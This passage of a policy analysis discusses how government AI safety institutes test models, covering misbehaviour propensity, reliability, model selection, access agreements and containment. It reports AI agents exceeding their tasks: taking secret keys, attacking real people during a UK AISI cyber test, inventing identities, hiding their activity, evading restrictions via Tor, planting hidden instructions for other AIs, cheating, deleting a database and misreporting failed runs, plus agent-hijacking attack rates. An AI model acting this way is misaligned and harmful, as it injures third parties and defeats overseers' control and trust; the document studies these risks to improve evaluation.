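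Milder versions also occur in ordinary work, though. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents and had GPT-6 Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the results as serious misbehaviour, which OpenAI defines as something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one, the user had asked about duplicate notifications, and GPT-6 Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's messages. The rate is very low, about half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the cases seemed to be part of a larger plan. But at the same rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 cases. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) similarly argues that the institute's own incident matters beyond testing, because people increasingly give models long tasks without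 supervision.

The main argument for lower priority is that the scenarios are contrived. The agent faces a nearly impossible task with one forbidden way to complete it. GPT-6 Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. UK AISI accepts that if the model attacks only when it correctly concludes that the target is fake, the results are much weaker evidence about how it would behave in real use.

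*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reply. The researchers rebuilt UK AISI's incident as a simulation and ran Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the incident's most serious case, through it many more times. The model frequently decided that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It had made the same mistake in the original incident, when the people were real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A model's belief that it is in a simulation is therefore a poor excuse, because the belief can be wrong. The results show that the behaviour deserves attention, but not how common it would be outside a test.

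It is harder to measure how often a model would act without human control in everyday use, because rates from artificial scenarios don't carry over. OpenAI's replay of its employees' tasks is a promising way to get more realistic estimates. Each replay kept the real conversation up to the last step, and another model simulated the tools. When a judge model had to pick the real ending from a pair, it chose GPT-6 Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the replays were fairly realistic. A government institute doesn't have millions of real conversations, but it could ask developers to run replays to its specifications and let it inspect the serious cases.

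The institute can then check whether the models that do worst in its own simulations also do worst in the replays and cause more incidents in use. Until somebody has done this for several models, a bad propensity result is a good reason to monitor an agent more closely or give it fewer permissions, but a weaker reason to block a release, unless the model also has capabilities that would make its misbehaviour hard to stop.

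## Should an institute also test whether models are reliable?

Reliability is how consistently and correctly a model does what its users need, including in unusual conditions. Many AI failures involve neither an attacker nor an agent that escapes control. For example, New York City's government ran a chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, although nobody had tried to trick it. Governments disagree about how much reliability testing a safety institute should do.

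### The parts of reliability

The accuracy of an agent that decides parking permit applications is the share it decides correctly. The agent is consistent if it makes the same decision when the same application comes in twice. It is robust if it still decides correctly when an applicant words the request differently, when a database fails to respond, or when someone hides instructions in an uploaded document. It should also stop and pass a case to staff when necessary.

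*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar list from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. It measures consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's confidence is a good guide to its results) and safety (how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm that does). It treats accuracy separately because a very capable agent can be erratic and a limited one dependable. It does not cover deliberate attacks.

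An average score shows little about how reliable a model is. Suppose a council runs every permit application through two agents five times, and each agent gets 80% of the decisions right. The first agent gets the same four-fifths of applications right every time, while the second gets each application right four times out of five. The council can learn which applications the first agent gets wrong and give them to staff, but it has to check everything the second one does.

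Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over the tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36. An agent that failed every time would also score 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

Averages are even less informative about long jobs. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success at each step of a ten-step job finishes 0.9¹⁰ of its jobs, or about 35%. To finish 90% of them, it would have to succeed at about 99% of the steps. If the 90% agent caught and corrected half of its errors, it would succeed at 95% of the steps and finish about 60% of its jobs.

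Real errors often aren't independent. Suppose an agent gets 90% of the steps right across a set of ten-step jobs. It finishes 90% of the jobs if the errors all fall in the same tenth of them, but none if every job contains exactly one error. A test of single steps would give the same score in both cases, so evaluators need to test whole jobs.

### How reliable are current agents?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and working with files, and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds.

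| Part | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Low for all models |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats | Most models coped with failures and new formats; many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Stated confidence now matches average success better, but on assistant tasks it is no better at separating successes from failures |
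| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules in the airline tasks | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the commonest problem |

Over two years of new models, reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the assistant tasks, while accuracy rose much more. Wherever they could, the researchers turned off the setting that makes models vary their answers, so that setting didn't cause the inconsistency. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do the same task in more ways.

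The predictability result matters most for a public service that wants to pass doubtful cases to staff. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which cases it got wrong.

These results come from two sets of tasks, with one set of supporting tools for each, so they are a rough guide to agents in general. The airline benchmark also shows how a bad test can make an agent look unreliable. Of its original 50 tasks, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer is scored as overconfident. Removing the faulty tasks improved almost every agent's predictability score.

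Newer models are more accurate, but they still produce work that someone has to correct. The research group Epoch AI gave six of them tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so an organisation that chose between them on benchmarks alone would have missed this gap.

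The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan in which an agent checks its own work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. Astra gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the finished report might easily have believed it.

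Epoch's test measures the quality of whole pieces of work against a demanding standard. It doesn't show how much a model's work varies between attempts, and a research group's tasks may be harder than most office work. Still, a model that meets 82% of the requirements provides less than 82% of the benefit, because someone has to find out which requirements it missed.

### Other languages and other users

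A government that serves people in several languages needs to know whether a model works equally well in all of them. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a joint exercise on this question by the international network of institutes, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. According to Korea AISI, the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They had trouble with imperfect translations, graders' subjective judgements and the limits of automatic marking. If a model scores lower in Korean than in English, the cause may be the model, the translated question or the marker. An institute needs native speakers to check a sample before it concludes that the model is the cause.

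The network's next joint exercise, in 2025, tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes its purpose as aligning the participants' approaches to testing agents. Like the language exercise, this exercise mainly tested methods, so it doesn't rank models by how far a government can trust them.

The user's opinion can also change the answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user instead of thinking critically about what the user says. In controlled experiments, UK AISI's Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026, *Ask don't tell*) gave models similar content as questions and as statements. They used 440 prompt variations on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and rephrasing statements as questions reduced the bias towards agreement by 24%, according to Science in Parliament's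 *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*.

Someone who writes "I don't qualify for this benefit" may therefore get a worse answer than someone who asks "Do I qualify?" A test of only neutral questions would miss this problem, which harms people who already have the wrong idea. An institute can extend an existing test to cover it, with little extra work, by also writing each question as a confident, mistaken statement.

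For many uses, an institute should compare a model with whatever people would do without it. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports UK AISI trials with voters that compared chatbots with ordinary web searches. Counting only the chatbots' mistakes would not have shown whether voters were better or worse off using them. Similarly, a council should compare a permit agent with its own staff, who also make mistakes.

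### The argument over scope

The first reason for government testing is that unreliable agents can harm people who didn't choose them. A company that buys a bad agent can cancel the contract, but someone who wrongly loses a benefit can't switch to another agent. The second reason is that failures can happen in many places at once. If a hospital, a welfare office and a water company all build on the same model, one bad update could affect all three on the same day.

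The market may not expose unreliable models in time, because benchmarks usually report one accuracy figure from a single run. Customers also care about reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* says that many US agencies could gain a lot from AI agents but don't use them because of a risk-averse culture and fears about security. The fears it lists include misbehaving agents as well as deliberate attacks. If it is right, credible tests would let agencies adopt the better agents sooner and keep out the worst ones.

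On the other hand, developers already have a strong commercial reason to make their models reliable. Recent progress partly supports leaving the testing to them, since newer models break fewer rules and estimate their average success more accurately. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. But commercial pressure has improved consistency much less so far. Developers may also accept a failure rate that is acceptable for a coding assistant, whose user reviews the work, but too high for an agent that sends out benefit decisions overnight.

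Outsiders can also do much of the testing, which weakens the case for a government institute doing it more than the commercial argument does. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University needed no state secrets or special legal powers to test 15 commercial models. An institute's classified knowledge gives it no advantage in judging, for example, whether a model handles airline refunds correctly.

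Sector regulators know things an AI institute would have to learn from scratch, such as which dosing errors kill patients. But they are less well placed to study what all these products have in common. The regulators of health, finance and energy would waste effort if each measured how often the same model changes its answer when someone rewords a question.

The objection about staff is the hardest to answer. Engineers who are testing whether a model handles refunds correctly can't spend that time testing whether it can carry out cyberattacks. Developers and regulators can also correct many ordinary mistakes after release, once people complain. The case for relying on later correction is weaker for infrastructure, where an agent's first serious mistake could cut off a city's water.

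A small institute should therefore not become a general tester of AI products. It can repeat and reword the tests it already runs, report how much the results vary, and publish the method for regulators to use. This mostly takes computing time. Work on a particular service should go to the regulator that knows it, and the institute should lend a specialist when a failure could be severe or affect several sectors.

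### How governments divide the work

Britain and the United States are close to this division, though perhaps more by accident than design. UK AISI has no reliability domain, and its studies of sycophancy and voters grew out of research on AI's influence on people. CAISI's main work on reliability is agent security. According to Korea AISI, the United States helped lead the network's early joint testing, but UK AISI's account of the agent exercise doesn't list the United States among the nine participants.

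Japan and Singapore give more weight to how AI products work in use. Japan's institute does so in its 2024 guide. Singapore has gone further by testing products that companies already use. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes a pilot that brings together specialist testing companies and firms that have deployed generative AI. A government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the pilot with the AI Verify Foundation, partly to develop a market for independent testing.

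Singapore's arrangement addresses the shortage of staff well because private testers do most of the work. It also helps the government learn which methods to turn into standards. It is less useful for finding the worst products, since a firm that expects a bad result has little reason to volunteer. A regulator with legal powers would have to examine those products.

### When does unreliability become a security matter?

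Unreliability is a security problem when someone can cause the failure on purpose. If an agent wrongly pays one invoice in 1,000, a company that receives 10,000 invoices a year will make about ten wrong payments. But if a fraudster discovers wording that triggers the error, every invoice the fraudster sends could be paid, and the average error rate would no longer be much use for estimating the likely loss.

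In agent hijacking, an attacker's hidden instructions can make an agent send out private data or run malicious code. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows how easily a test can understate this danger. CAISI's staff attacked an agent based on Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best new attack, which experts designed for that model, succeeded 81% of the time. In a separate measurement, allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

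Those percentages are too old to describe current agents, but the lessons about method still hold. An attacker can send the same e-mail many times and needs to succeed only once. If an agent resists 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An institute should therefore report how often hijacking succeeds after many attempts, as well as after one. The case for government involvement is stronger for hijacking than for ordinary errors, because security agencies know which attackers are active, and a hostile state could target many of the government's AI agents at once.

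An agent can also do damage without an attacker by exceeding its instructions. In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating* reports on UK AISI research in which nearly every model tried to cheat or cut corners to complete its tasks. The US government treats such behavior as part of agent security. Its request for information in the Federal Register (2026) covers models that pursue misaligned objectives, including by specification gaming, or meeting the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose.

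An agent that cuts corners on a spreadsheet has a quality problem, but the same behavior becomes a security problem when the agent has access that lets it harm other people, as in the unsanctioned attacks of 2026. The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. An agent that can draft a refund but not pay it does less harm when it fails, whether because a fraudster has hijacked it or because it has misread its instructions.

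Evaluators should keep severe failures out of any average. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score high. An agency deciding whether to use an agent needs to know the worst thing the agent did in testing, how often it did it, and what access it had at the time.

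## Which models should be tested, and under what conditions?

Developers release more models than an institute can test thoroughly, so the institute has to choose which ones to test. It has to choose the test conditions just as carefully, because the same model can pass or fail a test depending on how evaluators set it up.

### How institutes pick models

Before anyone can run a new model, the best clue to its ability is how much computing went into training it, because models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. UK AISI used this clue in its first year to find models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, notes that this method could miss other dangerous systems. The EU's AI Act similarly presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

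The amount of computing used to train a model has become a poorer guide to its performance since then. A model can now use a lot of computing on a single task after training, and may beat a model that was trained with more. An institute can use the training figure to decide which models to look at first, but as soon as a model runs, a few general benchmarks will give a better indication of how well it is likely to perform.

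Wide use is a reason to test a model even if it is much less capable than the best models. If millions of people have a cheap model in their e-mail software, a flaw that lets outsiders hijack it exposes far more people than the same flaw in a model with few users. Popularity matters much less for weapons tests, because a terrorist can choose the most helpful model even if few other people use it.

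An institute should test open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release. It also doesn't need the developer's permission to test them. Foreign origin matters mainly because the institute usually has no agreement with a foreign developer, so it gets no early version or private briefing. In practice, the models that qualify as open-weight and those that qualify as foreign are often the same. For example, CAISI (2026) judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June.

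### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, AISI used its graded cyber tasks and cyber ranges to compare two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. It chose these two because each might have been the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it was released.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap between releases |
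|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | One range, "The Last Ones" | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

UK AISI puts the overall gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It has fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats the range results as weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full ability, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

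The gap depends on what evaluators measure. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on benchmarks from five domains. That is three months more than the gap UK AISI found on short cyber tasks. An institute that wants to know when criminals will have a particular skill should measure the gap for that skill.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published their results on 23 July, while there was still time to warn defenders. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reported.

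ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack when given 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so for 20 flaws on average.

The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but far behind the leading American models at 28.5. Yet the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best closed models.

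An attacker who can keep trying may care more about that one success than about the average. A real company might notice the failed attempts, though, whereas the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The assessment was also preliminary, and the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

### What the lag is good for

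If a closed model can do something dangerous today, the lag gives an estimate of when anyone will be able to download a model that can do the same. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made a jump in April 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models of similar ability would arrive between August and November. UK AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight developers would repeat that jump, and Kimi K3 had not repeated it by July.

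Even a rough date is useful because, before then, the institute can work out which attacks the closed model makes easier, and the national cyber agency can tell hospitals and water companies what to fix first. Four months is enough time to install software updates, but rarely enough to replace an old control system. This notice could also suddenly disappear if someone stole the weights of a leading closed model or its developer published them, so the institute should plan around the short end of the range.

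### The conditions that change a result

What a test measures depends on whether the developer's safeguards are on or off. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the evaluators tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3 had its own safeguards, which didn't stop it from attempting attacks. This comparison ranks the models' ability fairly, but a criminal can use only the public versions of the American models, with the safeguards on. For some attacks, Kimi K3 may already have been more useful to a criminal. An institute can measure both full ability and what criminals can get from the public versions by running the main tests with safeguards off and a smaller set with them on.

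Test results also depend on the tools a model is given. A model that can search the web, save files and retry after an error will often finish a task that it would fail in a plain chat window. If a developer adds such a tool after release, the earlier result no longer applies to the product. Evaluators can also overestimate a model's abilities if they improve their prompts and tools on the same tasks they use for scoring. UK AISI keeps separate tasks for the two purposes.

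Institutes that test before release often get an unfinished version. For example, UK AISI's 2025 alignment tests covered a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, according to AISI's list of publications. Later training can change what a model can do and what it refuses to do, so the institute should repeat a sample of its tests on the final version. But if it waits for the final version to begin testing, safeguards on the public product can hide a dangerous ability, and usage limits can prevent it from running enough tests.

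Test results also depend on the computing budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* ran leading models on seven benchmarks with different token limits, extending the experiments in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, with especially large gains in cybersecurity and software development, according to The Decoder. Models used more tokens on tasks that would take a human expert longer, and newer models gained more from a larger budget than older ones.

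That last finding means a fixed limit can understate progress. Suppose an old model succeeds on 40% of tasks with a small budget and 44% with a large one, while its successor succeeds on 50% and 70% (invented figures). The measured improvement is 10 percentage points with the small budget and 26 with the large one.

Comparisons between models can change less than their scores when test conditions change. UK AISI first ran its short cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it allowed 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

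Many tests are affordable even with large token budgets. A run of The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so ten runs with Opus 4.6 would cost about $850. UK AISI has also released optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are still uncertain and stops where they are already precise. The right maximum budget depends on the threat model, because a state can spend far more on one attack than a lone criminal can. Reports are most useful when they give results at several budgets, so that officials can find those relevant to the attacker they are worried about.

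### Access by agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first voluntary agreements with the American institute in August 2024, according to NIST. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers. Cybersecurity Dive called the new agreements a significant reversal for the Trump administration, which had earlier abolished AI security reviews as too burdensome. It also reported that the administration was considering mandatory reviews of all new models, and that nobody yet knew what standards CAISI would apply.

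UK AISI also relies on voluntary access, as Country News notes. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said the institute was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

The weakness of this approach showed in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted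 a model to UK AISI.

By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI had done nothing to lose its access. Any institute outside the United States runs the same risk with American models, because it needs the goodwill of both the company and the US government.

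### The EU's legal powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models without a developer's invitation, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are most useful against a developer that refuses to cooperate. They may work less well for exploring what a new model can do, which is easier when the company's engineers help set up the tests and explain odd results. A company that expects a fine has reason to have its lawyers answer questions instead of its engineers. Voluntary testing with legal powers in reserve would probably produce better evidence than either alone.

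Lawyers disagree about whether the powers cover models still in research. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the exemption covered such testing. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

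If those lawyers are right, the EU's powers begin only when a model goes on sale. UK AISI thinks that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The exemption makes sense for experiments that affect nobody outside the laboratory, but is much harder to justify once an agent has attacked a stranger's computer. Voluntary agreements can allow testing before release, and CAISI has evaluated some unreleased models, but this depends on developers choosing to hand them over.

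### How much time, and how deep a look?

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define "appropriate" precisely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to three standards the Code mentions.

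| Level | What evaluators can do | Information they get | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates; low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some of the model's internal data, such as the probability it gives each possible next word | Substantial | State of the art | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Examine the whole model and train it further | Comprehensive | More innovative processes | Step changes in capability; tests that decide whether a release goes ahead |

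Deeper access mainly reduces the chance of missing a dangerous ability. An evaluator at AL3 can train a model to stop refusing, or look inside it for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. But the evaluator also learns things that a thief or competitor would want, such as the weak points of the developer's filters. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and legal agreements, as other industries do. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published a report on secure access for outside evaluators (2026) that includes a matrix of kinds of access and security risks. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't have to decide how much access to give an institute, because the institute can download the whole model from the first day.

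Evaluators are often limited more by time than by access. UK AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues found that the time evaluators get before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. A few days is enough to run automated tests, but hardly enough to find out why a model failed one, fix the set-up and try again. Longer testing takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. An institute with only a few days should concentrate on tests that could change the release decision, and leave the rest until the model is public.

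### When the test itself caused harm

In late July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models through a challenge 122 times in total to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. To see what a capable attacker could achieve, it gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. UK AISI reported on 4 August that, between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond their task in ten of the runs and took 19 actions against real people and organisations.

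Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 must account for nine of the ten runs. It had 43 runs, which means it went out of bounds in about one in five.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It used the anonymity network Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions.

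The agent also sent messages and files to real people, trying to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. It planted hidden instructions where it thought other AI systems might read and obey them. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with directions for using accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused access tokens that another agent had left to try to recover accounts, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by CyberScoop.

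None of the most serious attempts succeeded, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected a file was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. UK AISI admits that several attempts came close to succeeding, that stopping them depended on people being careful, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

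The institute's security team noticed the Tor traffic on the morning of 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days, because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detection after the event would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

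UK AISI found several causes. The task was very hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. The law firm Pinsent Masons highlights another factor from the technical report: nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. The institute had accepted open internet access for earlier, weaker models, and says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough.

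UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. It would control internet access much more tightly, monitor evaluations in real time with the power to block an agent, and redesign its tests to account for the possibility that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, and they check that each task can be solved in the intended way. On 1 October, about two months after the incident, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the changes were in place and that most evaluation could resume.

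### How the safety of a test limits what an institute can run

The most informative cyber test would give a very capable agent access to the real internet and no safeguards, since a serious attacker could use one under the same conditions. After July, an institute can hardly justify that combination. But without internet access, an agent may fail only because it couldn't download a tool, and officials could mistake this for a lack of skill.

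An institute can recover some of the realism by keeping local copies of the software that agents usually download, or by having other language models simulate websites, as UK AISI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Simulations take work to build, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in them.

Containment also has to improve as fast as models do. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government's cyber security service published in November, warns testers not to rely on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards to control it. It recommends giving agents few permissions, using passwords and keys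 that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

Other evaluators have had similar trouble. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that in October, agents in a test involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the research group's website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. OpenAI has said that it will review outside testers' requests to give its models internet access. This precaution is sensible, but it also gives a developer a respectable reason to refuse the test most likely to embarrass it. Institutes should publish which test conditions they asked for and didn't get.

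An institute should count the possible harm from a test when deciding whether to run it. In the earlier invented example, a test of whether a model could move through a hospital's network was worth £7 million. If the agent had a 10% chance of escaping and doing £100 million of damage, the expected harm would be £10 million and the test would not be worth running. If better containment cut that chance to 1%, the expected harm would fall to £1 million, and the test would be worth running as long as the containment cost less than £6 million. Many later tests can use the same secure environment, so an institute may gain more by building one than by adding another range. Until an institute has a secure environment, it should leave the most dangerous agent tests to one that does.

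## How often must evaluations be repeated?

An evaluation result applies to one model, set up in one way and judged against one threat. Any of these can change within weeks, and the old result may then be wrong. An institute needs to know which changes require a new test, and how long it can safely wait between tests if it notices no change.

### What makes an old result invalid?

A new model is the clearest reason to test again, but an update that its developer describes as small may also be much more capable than the previous version. In its 2024 account of its first year of testing, UK AISI suggested testing whenever a model beats the best existing ones on general benchmarks, even if it is still in training.

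Further training can improve capabilities as much as a new model can. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then usually improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so a judgment based on pretraining would have badly underestimated o3.

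Better tools or prompting can raise a model's ability without any training. AISI's examples include web search, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. If an outside programmer publishes better software for running agents, many models may become more capable on the same day without any announcement from their developers.

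Models also perform better with a larger computing budget, so old results understate what they can do. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau in these gains on UK AISI's cyber ranges. As computing prices fall, a criminal with £100 can afford a longer attempt each year, so a result measured at a fixed computing budget becomes less relevant even if the model stays the same.

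A skill that is tolerable in a model available to 50 vetted companies may be dangerous in a public model, because anyone can use it. AISI found that open-weight models catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks within months, so an institute that discovers a dangerous skill in a closed model can immediately schedule tests of the open-weight models likely to gain it.

The meaning of a model's score can change when the threat changes, even if the score stays the same. Suppose a model can break into one old type of water-pump controller. This ability matters less once water companies replace the controllers, and more if a hostile state starts looking for them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that the progress of frontier models had changed the risk calculation for all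 of them.

An institute rarely has to repeat every evaluation after one of these events. If a developer adds web search, the institute should first rerun the tests that the model failed for lack of information. If the threat changes, the institute may need a different threshold but no new test.

### Calendar, compute, stage or capability?

Early company policies mostly tied repeat evaluations to growth in computing power. Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. It also required tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's first framework, published that December, called for tests after a more than twofold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for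 tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The companies chose different multiples, which suggests that all three were educated guesses.

A rule that ties repeat evaluations to increases in effective compute is easy to plan around, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. But there is no agreed way to estimate how much effective compute a better reinforcement learning method adds. Such a rule also misses most changes outside training, such as wider access or a new threat.

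Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, for example by time, training compute, development stage or user access. They also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and review their whole safety framework every year.

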